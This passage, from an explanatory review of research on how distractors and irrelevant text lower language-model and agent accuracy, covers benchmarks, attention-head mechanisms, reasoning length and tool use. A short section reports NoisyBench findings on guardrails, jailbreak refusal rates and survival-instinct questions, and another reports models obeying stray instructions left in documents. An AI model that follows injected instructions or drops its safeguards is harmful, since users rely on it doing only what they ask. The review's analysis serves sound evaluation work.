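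| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 50.3 | 134 → 286 |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 68.1 | 54.7 | 184 → 261 |

GPT-5.4 lost 13.4 points without thinking and only 1.7 at high effort, where it started so close to 100 per cent that it had little room to fall. Its odds of a right answer fell to about 0.57 times their original value without thinking and 0.51 times at high effort, so by this measure the distractors did at least as much harm at high effort. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the factors are 0.27 without thinking and 0.72 with it, so thinking does seem to have protected that model. The 1.7-point loss matters more for deciding whether to deploy GPT-5.4, but the odds, or harder tasks, would better show whether it has learned to ignore distractors.

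Items that are too hard for a model can make the measured loss from a distractor too small. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 without thinking got only 11.9 per cent of the tasks with false conclusions right, usually answering "unknown" instead. These tasks make up a third of the benchmark and probably added little to the model's measured loss, so its loss on tasks it could otherwise solve was probably larger than 13.4 points.

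The smallest differences in the table are uncertain. For example, GPT-5.4 at high effort did slightly better with 5 distractors than with none. Zheng and colleagues took one answer per task, didn't repeat the clean runs, and ran the GPT, Gemini and Claude models at a temperature of 1, which allows a fair amount of random variation. The language model that writes the tasks also produces all of a task's rules in one pass, including the distractors, so the clean and distracted versions may differ in wording as well. These problems can't explain losses of 9 points or more that grow fairly steadily with the number of distractors.

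The researchers controlled for prompt length, but only on Qwen3-32B, the model that lost the most accuracy. Twenty distractors add about 600 tokens to a task. Accuracy was 76.7 per cent on the clean tasks, 75.7 per cent with 600 tokens of placeholder text added, and 50.3 per cent with the distractors. By the formula used in the worked example, the distractors' content, rather than their length, accounts for 96 per cent of the loss. The researchers also compared individual tasks and found that some answers went from wrong to right, but more went from right to wrong.

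#### Rules that have nothing to do with the question

The distractor test in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* uses more distractors, but easier ones. The model must always follow a chain of four rules, and the number of irrelevant rules mixed in with them doubles repeatedly from 1 to 128. All the names are random strings, and the distractor rules are meant to share none of them with the chain. The study tests sixteen open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics card, with 20 puzzles for each number of irrelevant rules.

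Qwen3.5-9B and several other models, including some with no thinking mode, still answered every puzzle correctly with 128 irrelevant rules. Three small models fell to 80 per cent accuracy with the same number. The lowest score was 65 per cent, by the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 irrelevant rules. The study classes this model as one of its larger ones. Its score includes one reply that was marked wrong because it had no readable answer.

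Each of these scores rests on 20 puzzles, so the 95 per cent interval for a score of 65 per cent runs from about 43 to 82 per cent, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 84 per cent. The study stopped testing most models once they fell below 95 per cent, so DeepSeek-R1 has no result at 128 rules. The distractor test has no version with zero distractors, so the nearest comparison is a separate test of chains without distractors, in which most models had perfect or near-perfect scores.

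A more serious problem is that the correct answer in the distractor test is always "true". A model that answers "true" to everything would get a perfect score without ignoring any distractors. The models that answer without thinking may be doing this. When another part of the study put a contradiction among the rules and expected "indeterminate", those models scored at or near zero, usually because they answered "true". Their perfect scores with 128 distractors are therefore weak evidence of robustness. QMFOLBench avoids this by using equal numbers of true, false and unknown conclusions.

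Even so, the two studies are reasonably consistent. Twenty rules that share terms with the question lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by more than 9 points, while 128 rules with no terms in common did not lower the accuracy of some much smaller models. But the QMFOLBench puzzles are also longer and more complicated, so the type of distractor may not explain the whole difference. In GSM-DC, the dataset of maths problems built from graphs, distractors likewise reduced accuracy more on problems with more steps.

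Some reports give relative losses, which look larger than losses in percentage points. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which documents that didn't contain the answer cut a model's score on factual questions by 30 to 40 per cent of its original value. A model that started at 50 per cent would lose 15 to 20 percentage points.

### Does length alone lower accuracy?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the harm done by length from the harm done by failing to find the relevant text or being distracted by the rest. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge, put the information at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. When asked in a separate run to recite the original problems, Llama-3.1-8B could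 repeat 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word at the full length, but its accuracy on them still fell by 24.2 per cent.

Because that filler consisted of essays, which might distract a model, the researchers replaced it with blank space. Accuracy on the two small models they tested still fell by at least 7 per cent at the full length. It also fell when they moved the information next to the question, so distance alone wasn't the cause. When they masked the filler, so that the model couldn't read it but the gap in the text remained, accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points. Larger commercial models lost less from blank space. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths at 30,000 tokens and none on a simple addition task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on the maths.

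Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on tasks such as finding one sentence in a long text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, even though the task stayed the same. The position of the sentence made no notable difference across the 11 places tested. Chroma also added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as advice from a professor when the question asked about a classmate. Adding one of these sentences lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer texts, so testing a distractor only in a short prompt may underestimate its effect late in an agent's task.

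Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with versions cut down to the roughly 300 relevant tokens, and every model did better on the short versions. The comparison is realistic but doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the full histories also contain some distractors and the model has to find the relevant parts.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes the idea that length itself lowers accuracy. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, and then asked for the code. A very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still got at least 96 per cent right with 32,000 tokens of this filler. When Liu masked the same filler, as Du and colleagues had done, accuracy fell to about half. Masking is therefore a poor control for length, because it seems to lower accuracy itself, probably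 because such gaps never occur in training.

Blank space may be a poor control too. On general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 59.1 per cent with no filler, 57.5 with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0 with the same amount of blank space. Ordinary prose isn't perfectly neutral either, as Chroma found that models did better when the surrounding text had its sentences shuffled than when it made sense. The safest choice is to run two kinds of readable filler and check that they give similar results.

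Liu's other main result is harder to interpret. When the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the right one, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. But every prompt of that length contained statements that gave the river a different code, about 50 on average in the longest prompts. Nothing in the prompt shows which code is right, so these items don't meet the requirement that a distractor leave the correct answer unchanged. In shorter prompts that happened to contain no conflicting code, accuracy stayed between 97 and 100 per cent. The experiment shows that small models can find a fact in a lot of neutral text, but it provides little evidence of how well they resist valid distractors.

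The general-knowledge test with readable filler also stopped at about 4,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about reasoning over long prompts, as Liu acknowledges. In the more recent *Reasoning Shift*, putting a long stretch of Shakespeare in front of 400 olympiad problems lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 74.5 to 67.8 per cent and gpt-oss-120b's from 73.8 to 64.0. Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 82.8 to 80.3, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it lost nothing, while gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points. Length, or the presence of any unrelated text, can therefore still reduce accuracy for some 2026 models on hard problems. The loss depends heavily on the model and the task, and the one point that Qwen3-32B lost with 600 tokens of filler doesn't indicate how much it would lose with 30,000. A tester should therefore run the filler control at the lengths the agent's transcripts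 reach.

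## Why irrelevant text changes a model's answer

A paired test measures how much a distractor lowers accuracy, but not why. An agent that copies an irrelevant number into its answer needs a different remedy from one that reasons its way to using that number. Researchers have traced some causes to the internal workings of small models and others to the written reasoning of larger ones.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 150 times as likely. The model calculates the scores in a series of layers, and tokens influence each other through components called attention heads. At each position, a head spreads its attention over the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1,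 and adds the information it collects to the model's internal state at that position. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in many of these experiments, has 1,024 heads. Anyone with access to a model's weights can switch off individual heads and see how the logits change.

### Copying from the prompt

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a word in the prompt becomes more likely as a model's next word, even when it is irrelevant to the question. They call this contextual entrainment and observed it in all five models they tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. They placed a short text before a question, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and measured the change in the logits. The text was a statement that bananas are white inside, a statement that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, or the random word "Promotion". In each case, the text's key word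 ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion") became more likely as the next word, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100.

These words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, though, so even a hundredfold rise would leave them at 10 per cent or less. On questions about capital cities, an irrelevant statement moved the wrong city from about 1,757th place to 38th, on average, among Llama-3.1-8B's candidates, but the right city stayed first with a logit 7.69 higher. Copying is more likely to change the answer when the model is less certain. On questions about the colour of the inside of a fruit, the right answer's logit was on average only 0.97 higher than the distractor's, which corresponds to odds of less than 3 to 1.

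False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so copying depends partly on meaning. Some distracting statements improved the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but it favoured "Spanish" when a statement about Russia's language came first.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an adjustable switch to every head. They then trained the switches to find a small set of heads that, when turned off, gave the right answer the largest lead over the distractor. For capital cities, the set contained 36 heads. Turning them off made the wrong city fall back from 38th to about 1,290th in the model's ranking, while performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation dropped only slightly.

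The procedure chose different heads for different kinds of question, which suggested that each kind would need a different set switched off. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found that the sets partly overlap. Searching on a mixture of 19 kinds of question, they chose 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching these off restored, on average, 146 per cent of the lead that the right answer had lost, compared with 140 per cent for heads chosen separately for each kind. A figure above 100 per cent means that the right answer ended up further ahead than it was before the distractor was added.

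### Interference with the right answer

Copying can make the right answer less likely by raising the logits of other answers, but that doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit would fall. *The Intrusion Pathway* investigates this drop. Its main example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which the model should complete with "Berlin". The table shows how the logit of "Berlin" changes when different text is placed before this prompt.

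| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

"Computers are useful" makes "Berlin" about three times less likely relative to any word whose logit stays the same, even though it doesn't suggest another capital. The longer sentence about computers makes "Berlin" ten times less likely, lowering it nearly as much as the false statement about Munich does. Short irrelevant statements lowered the right answer's logit in four of the five models tested but raised it slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

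The researchers ran each question with and without irrelevant text and measured how much each head contributed directly to the right answer's logit. They then gave each head a score:

intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's contribution to the right answer).

If a head gives 30 per cent of its attention to the irrelevant text and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, it scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on that question. It scores zero if its contribution rises or if it gives the text no attention. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

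They then measured separately what these heads took from the irrelevant text and what they took from the question. The information from the irrelevant text mostly promoted words related to it, such as "Computers", and had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads passed on less information from the question. In GPT-2 XL, where the fall was largest, the heads' combined contribution to the right answer dropped by 2.95, and the part from the irrelevant text accounted for only 0.04 of that.

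Any added text may cause some of the loss of support for the right answer. When the researchers used neutral filler instead of no text as the baseline, the heads still promoted the distractor's words, but much of that loss disappeared. The loss clearly remained only in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL with passages of about 100 tokens. This is another reason to run the filler control.

None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 copying heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself. But the two sets also differ in location, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the model's layers, compared with 3 of the 36 copying heads.

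#### Masking the heads and replacing the internal state

The researchers tried to reverse the damage in four models. They chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1 per cent of all heads, leaving out those that also retrieve useful information from the prompt. They then blocked these heads from attending to the added context at the position where the model writes its next token. Their attention shifts to the remaining tokens, so a head that had given the context a quarter of its attention now attends a third more strongly to the other tokens.

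Masking the ten heads recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks. Two were GSM-DC and GSM-IC, the maths datasets described earlier. The others were HotpotQA, which asks about Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA, which asks about medical abstracts. The original search for the heads used simple factual questions, but repeating it on the other tasks picked at least nine of the same ten. Masking twenty heads, including some that retrieve useful information, recovered only about 31 per cent.

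The average hides a lot of variation, as these accuracies in per cent show.

| Task and model | Clean | With distractors | About ten heads masked | Internal state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 47 | 59 | 67 |
| GSM-IC, Mistral-7B | 66 | 38 | 51 | 66 |
| HotpotQA, 4 extra passages, Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 | 44 | 66 |
| HotpotQA, 8 extra passages, Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 18 | 47 | 62 |
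| PubMedQA, 1 extra abstract, Pythia-6.9B | 62 | 66 | 57 | 62 |

With four extra passages, masking did not help Llama-3.1-8B. The extra abstract happened to help Pythia, and masking lowered its accuracy by 9 points. The average recovery also depends on which conditions it includes. The main results give a recovery of 63 per cent on PubMedQA, but the appendix, which compares all the interventions on the same conditions, gives 45 per cent. Using the appendix figure would lower the overall average to about 52 per cent.

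The last column shows the results of replacing the model's internal state at the final position, near the end of its calculation, with the state from a run on the same question without the distractor. The researchers did this at each step and recovered 97.6 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, which shows that nearly all the damage is present in that one state and can be reversed there. The method is useful as a diagnostic but can't serve as a remedy, because it requires a clean version of the prompt, and anyone who had one could use the model's answer to it. The high figure is also less surprising given how late the replacement happens. In Llama-3.1-8B, it happens at layer 30 of 32, when the model has already done most of the computation that determines the next token.

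Masking works without a clean run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Someone must also specify which part of the prompt to block. When the prompt contained both a useful statement and an irrelevant one, blocking both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. For the invoice agent, someone would first have to identify last year's invoice as irrelevant, and an agent that could do that reliably wouldn't need the mask.

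### From small models to agents

The studies of attention heads mostly used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and most of their measurements concern a single next word. An agent may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A slight push towards a wrong word could affect everything after it, or the agent could correct the error when it checks its work. *The Intrusion Pathway* didn't test code or conversations of several turns. Even ordinary chat training changes which heads the search picks, since only six of the ten were the same in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. It is therefore reasonable to infer that copying and interference cause errors in current agents, but these studies don't show it directly.

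Studies of model size don't settle how far these results apply to models of other sizes. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured copying in models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost to a false answer stated in the prompt fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, but the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. They suggest that larger models are better at rejecting false claims but also better at repeating patterns, and a random word contains no claim to reject. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested whole sentences on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but the sentence had a larger effect on the probability of other answers.

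Instructions left in a document are a different kind of distractor, and larger models can be worse at ignoring them. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to process documents containing stray notes such as "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all the notes. With thinking turned off, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66 per cent of the time, and the largest (235 billion) passed 38 per cent.

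### Reasoning that takes up the distractor

A reasoning model can also use a distractor in its written reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* with questions that need almost no reasoning. A typical prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The distractors are either statements with numbers, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code.

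In the controlled version of the experiment, the researchers asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew. With Python distractors, it fell to about 80 per cent in the controlled version. DeepSeek R1 did much worse. With five numerical distractors, its accuracy was 70 per cent for its shortest answers and 30 per cent for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with Python distractors it improved when asked to reason more.

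DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell only in the natural version. It didn't drop in the same way when the researchers asked for longer reasoning, so the model's long answers may have been a sign of confusion rather than the cause of its errors. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both versions, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm.

The models' written reasoning suggests that irrelevant text changed their answers because they tried to use everything in the prompt. They first focused on the irrelevant details, then considered the simple answer, then returned to the details. Trying to use everything is often sensible, since most school problems contain only what the solution needs, but it works poorly for an agent whose transcript is full of material it doesn't need.

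Models also made errors when a question's wording was familiar. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One mentions "a room of n people" and the chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. In the controlled version, adding distractors tended to make models more accurate, especially o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

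In later work, Lee and colleagues also report that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every benchmark and model they tested with hard negatives. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested models that can read images. Irrelevant sentences in the question made these models reason for longer and less accurately, but irrelevant objects in the picture lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning. When the distractors were objects, accuracy was closely related to how much of the reasoning described them. Reasoning length alone is therefore an unreliable sign that a distractor has affected a model.

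*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, with five versions of it trained to reason at length. Distracting details in the pictures lowered the original's accuracy by 6.3 points and the reasoning versions' by 8.1 to 12.8. The smallest gap between the original's loss and a reasoning version's is about nine questions out of 506, so chance could explain it, but all five reasoning versions lost more than the original. Blur and noise affected the reasoning versions about as much as the original, so weaker image perception is unlikely to explain their larger losses from distracting details.

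#### Checking less

Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, putting text from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad problems cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning from 28,771 tokens to 16,415. The models still worked on the right task, and any mention of the plays in their reasoning was a brief note that they were irrelevant. On easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12 per cent shorter than usual before its first candidate answer and 36 per cent shorter after it, where the model would normally check its work.

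To rule out differences in the reasoning itself, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue from the same point with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21 per cent of the time with no irrelevant text and 46 per cent of the time with about 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often with the longer prompt. An agent with a long transcript may therefore skip a check that it would have made in a short one.

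#### When more thinking helps

In other tests, thinking protects the model. It greatly reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's losses on the logic puzzles in QMFOLBench, and Sinha and colleagues found that it reduced self-conditioning. Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference. A model can count two fruits without thinking, so further reasoning adds little except chances to make mistakes. A logic puzzle takes several steps, and working through them may help the model more than the distractors hurt it. Gema and colleagues found no decline with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, where the distractors accompany a real calculation.

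A model may also do better if it has a way to tell what is relevant. In a logic puzzle, it can check whether a rule connects to the conclusion, and the invoice agent can check a date. Gema and colleagues found some evidence for this in a task where models predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study was the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Showing it examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

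The model matters too, since o3 and Claude Opus 4 behaved differently on the same questions. In the test with leftover instructions, thinking made ordinary Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters less accurate but helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues suggest that size and design both matter. Size alone can't explain the difference, because one of the models that thinking helped has only 30 billion parameters in total. None of these studies varied task difficulty, the means of judging relevance and the model's training separately, so a tester should try several thinking settings on the agent's own tasks. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

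### Telling the causes apart

A tester can narrow down the cause by changing a detail of the distractor and checking whether the wrong answer changes with it. In the invoice example, the tester could change last year's invoice from 60 to 70.

- If the agent's answer goes from 160 to 170, it is adding the invoice to the total. Its reasoning may show whether it missed the date or saw the date and included the invoice anyway.
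- If the answer goes from 60 to 70, the agent is reporting a number straight from the distractor, and copying is the likeliest explanation.
- If the agent answers 75 both times, it has left out the invoice for 25, and the amount on the old invoice has nothing to do with the mistake. Interference or a skipped check is more likely, and the tester should see whether neutral filler causes the same error.

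As in any paired test, each version needs several runs. The length of the reasoning and whether the agent checked its first answer are also worth recording. With an open model, the tester can also measure whether the right answer's logit falls or only the distractor's rises.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can't rule out a distractor as the cause of a changed answer. The models that dismissed Shakespeare as irrelevant still checked their work less and solved fewer problems.

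## Testing agents that use tools, files and retrieved text

In most of the tests described so far, the tester set the whole prompt in advance and the model only had to answer. An agent's own tool calls determine part of its prompt, so a distractor can change which tool the agent calls, what it reads afterwards and what it writes to files or databases.

Suppose last year's invoice mentions a credit note. The invoice agent may open another folder to look for the note and read ten more old documents, any of which could mislead it again. If it still reports the correct total of 100, the detour has only wasted time and tokens. But if it also wrongly changes an old ledger entry, the world state is wrong despite the correct answer. A test that checks only the answer would miss both the detour and the ledger error.

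A tester should judge success from the final state of the files and databases, check that the agent changed nothing else, and record how many steps, tokens and minutes the run took. The tester also has to reset everything the agent can write to before the next run, so that mistakes from one run don't become input to the next.

The agent may never open last year's invoice, so some runs of the distracted version contain no distractor. Comparing the runs in which the agent opened the file with those in which it didn't can mislead, because an agent that is already confused may open more files, and those runs might have gone badly anyway. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing all the runs that had the file in the folder against all the runs that didn't. Suppose the file lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points and the agent opens it in 40 per cent of the runs where it is present.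 Dividing 10 by 0.4 gives a loss of 25 points among the runs in which the agent opens the file, provided that the file has no effect when left closed.

Tools can also be distractors. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 327 retail tasks and a search function for finding tools among 1,665. Some of the tools closely resemble useful ones but are described as unreliable. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent of the tasks in the standard version and 11.4 per cent in the hardest one. The hardest version removes tools on the shorter routes to the answer, so the drop doesn't measure distraction. Both versions include the unreliable tools, so the benchmark has no clean baseline for measuring their effect.

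### NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench from eleven existing datasets. Three contain questions about retrieved documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), and three test reasoning (BBEH-Mini, the AIME 2025 maths competition and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond). Three more test what the researchers call alignment. BBQ tests for social bias, and the other two for signs of self-awareness and a survival instinct. The last two are the retail and airline tasks from TauBench, in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer.

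Each of the 2,766 questions appears without a distractor, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with hard negatives. The distractors come before the question and are mostly over 12,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for the reasoning and alignment questions, while the retrieval datasets already had their own.

The abstract reports a drop of up to 80 per cent. That figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models tested, and it depends heavily on the researchers' choice to average the eleven scores with the harmonic mean, which is 11 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The table compares the drops they report for hard negatives with the drops in the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the same scores.

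| Model | Ordinary mean, no distractor | Ordinary mean, hard negatives | Fall in ordinary mean (%) | Reported fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25 | 34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 40.3 | 36 | 43.9 |
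| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45 | 80.6 |

A single score near zero can pull a harmonic mean down sharply. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.2 on the retail tasks without distractors and 0.8 with hard negatives. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to only 0.49. Without the retail tasks, the harmonic mean falls by 51 per cent instead of 80.6. All these falls are relative to the score without distractors, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29 per cent is a loss of 23 points.

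The scoring on the tool tasks is also stricter than on the others. For most datasets, a question counts as solved if at least one of several attempts, usually eight, succeeds. On TauBench, every attempt has to succeed. Suppose a distractor lowers the chance of success per attempt from 90 to 80 per cent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds stays above 99.9 per cent, but the chance that four attempts all succeed falls from 66 to 41 per cent. The large falls on the tool tasks therefore do not prove that distractors do more harm when a model uses tools.

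Even so, the losses are large, affect every model and vary widely between tasks. On AIME, hard negatives cut DeepSeek-R1-0528's score from 76.0 to 41.4 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 93.0 to 90.0. All seven models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

#### Random text and safety

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random, harmless text is enough to get past a model's guardrails. They cite BBQ scores that they say fell with random distractors, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but their results table lists the lower scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chats, 84.0 and 85.0.

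But random chats sharply lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on other tests, from 84.4 to 53.7 on the survival-instinct questions and from 74.8 to 40.0 on the retail tasks. The evidence on guardrails is mixed. When the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38.1 to 49.0 per cent but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3 to 75.9 per cent.

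#### Checks on the distractors

After generating the hard negatives, the researchers had a language model check them and removed 2.7 per cent of the samples. The published prompts for this check don't suit the task well, because they describe the distractor as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. For example, the model had to check whether the distractor is a date if the answer is a date. The actual distractors are long documents, so some may have changed the answer without being caught.

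The main results have no neutral filler for comparison, so part of each loss may come from the added length. In another experiment, the researchers mixed different kinds of distractor while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures did more harm than any single kind, which is some evidence that content matters. When the distractors came after the question, random chats did the most harm, because the models tended to answer the last message in the chat. This gives harness developers a reason to repeat the user's request after a long block of retrieved text.

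#### When tools stop helping

The researchers also gave the models a workflow with several planning steps and tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The models did better with the workflow than without it on clean questions, but worse in all three conditions with distractors.

Lee and colleagues suggest three reasons why the workflow is vulnerable to distractors. It encourages the model to rely on what its tools return, early guesses based on a distractor re-enter the prompt at later steps, and a misled agent calls the retriever again and collects more irrelevant text. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately. The workflow also changes the instructions and the number of model calls, so the tools themselves may not be the cause.

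#### Longer reasoning

When the prompt contained hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and dataset tested. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on MuSiQue and the retail tasks.

The models chose how long to reason, so the long answers may again be a sign of confusion rather than the cause of the errors. In the same paper, the models also used more tokens and were less accurate when the distractor resembled the question more closely, which fits this explanation. To find out whether limiting reasoning would help an agent, a tester would have to set the limit and compare the results.

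### Are the tools to blame?

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared plain step-by-step reasoning with a tool-using agent on 500 school maths problems from GSM8K and a smaller set of HotpotQA questions. The agent had a calculator for the maths problems and also had search tools for the HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote four kinds of distracting sentence: background on the topic, paraphrases of the relevant facts, rumours ("reportedly"), and statements about someone else doing something similar. For a problem about Natalia selling clips, for instance, it wrote that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

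The table shows accuracy on the maths problems in per cent, with the four kinds of distractor averaged.

| Model | Plain reasoning, clean | Plain reasoning, distractors | Tool agent, clean | Tool agent, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2 | 90.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0 | 84.1 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Plain reasoning was more accurate than the tool agent both with and without distractors. Zhang and colleagues stress its advantage when distractors are present, but the advantage was larger without them. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was 17.8 points on clean problems and 13.2 on distracting ones. The distractors lowered the accuracy of plain reasoning in all three models and barely affected the tool agents. When the researchers gave the GPT-4.1-mini agent only clean text, its overall accuracy was 76.0 per cent, compared with 76.6 in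 the main test, so distractors explain almost none of its errors.

To find out what does explain them, the researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy over all the maths problems, clean and distracting together, was:

- 90.7 per cent with plain reasoning
- 86.8 per cent with the prompt format of a tool-using agent but no tools
- 48.8 per cent with a calculator that returned nothing useful
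- 76.6 per cent with a working calculator.

The paper attributes the 38-point drop between the second and third conditions to the tool-calling procedure itself, a kind of loss it calls the "tool-use tax". A working calculator recovered only 28 of those points. However, the agent was told to use the calculator for all arithmetic and never to calculate without it. An agent that follows this instruction can't solve the problem when the calculator is broken, so much of the drop may come from the instruction. The plain-reasoning prompt also asks for the working before the answer, while the agent's final reply gives the answer before the explanation. The comparison therefore reflects differences between the prompts as well as the use of tools.

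The most common failure was stopping after too few calculations, which accounted for about half of the GPT-4.1-mini agent's errors and a larger share of the Qwen agents'. A small classifier, trained to detect when an agent was about to stop too early and make it take another step, raised the Qwen3-4B agent's accuracy from 50.6 to 69.1 per cent on held-out problems but barely helped GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, plain reasoning led by at most 2.5 points.

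These results differ from NoisyBench's, where tools helped on clean questions and hurt on distracting ones. The distractors may explain part of the difference. NoisyBench adds thousands of tokens, while Zhang and colleagues add 22 short sentences that mostly avoid new numbers and are much milder than a distractor like last year's invoice. The models, tools and prompts also differ, so neither study shows whether tools generally make a model easier to distract.

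To answer the question for a particular agent, a tester needs to run it with and without tools, and in each case with and without distractors. The tester then compares how much distractors lower the score with tools and without them. For GPT-4.1-mini, distractors lowered the score by 3.1 points in plain reasoning and did not lower it when the model used tools. Reporting only the runs with distractors would have made the tools look like the source of the model's vulnerability.

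### Noise from users and tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. It adds ten kinds of noise to existing tests, which include airline, retail, delivery and in-store tasks as well as search questions. User noise consists of ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant information, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise consists of failed calls and results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant text.

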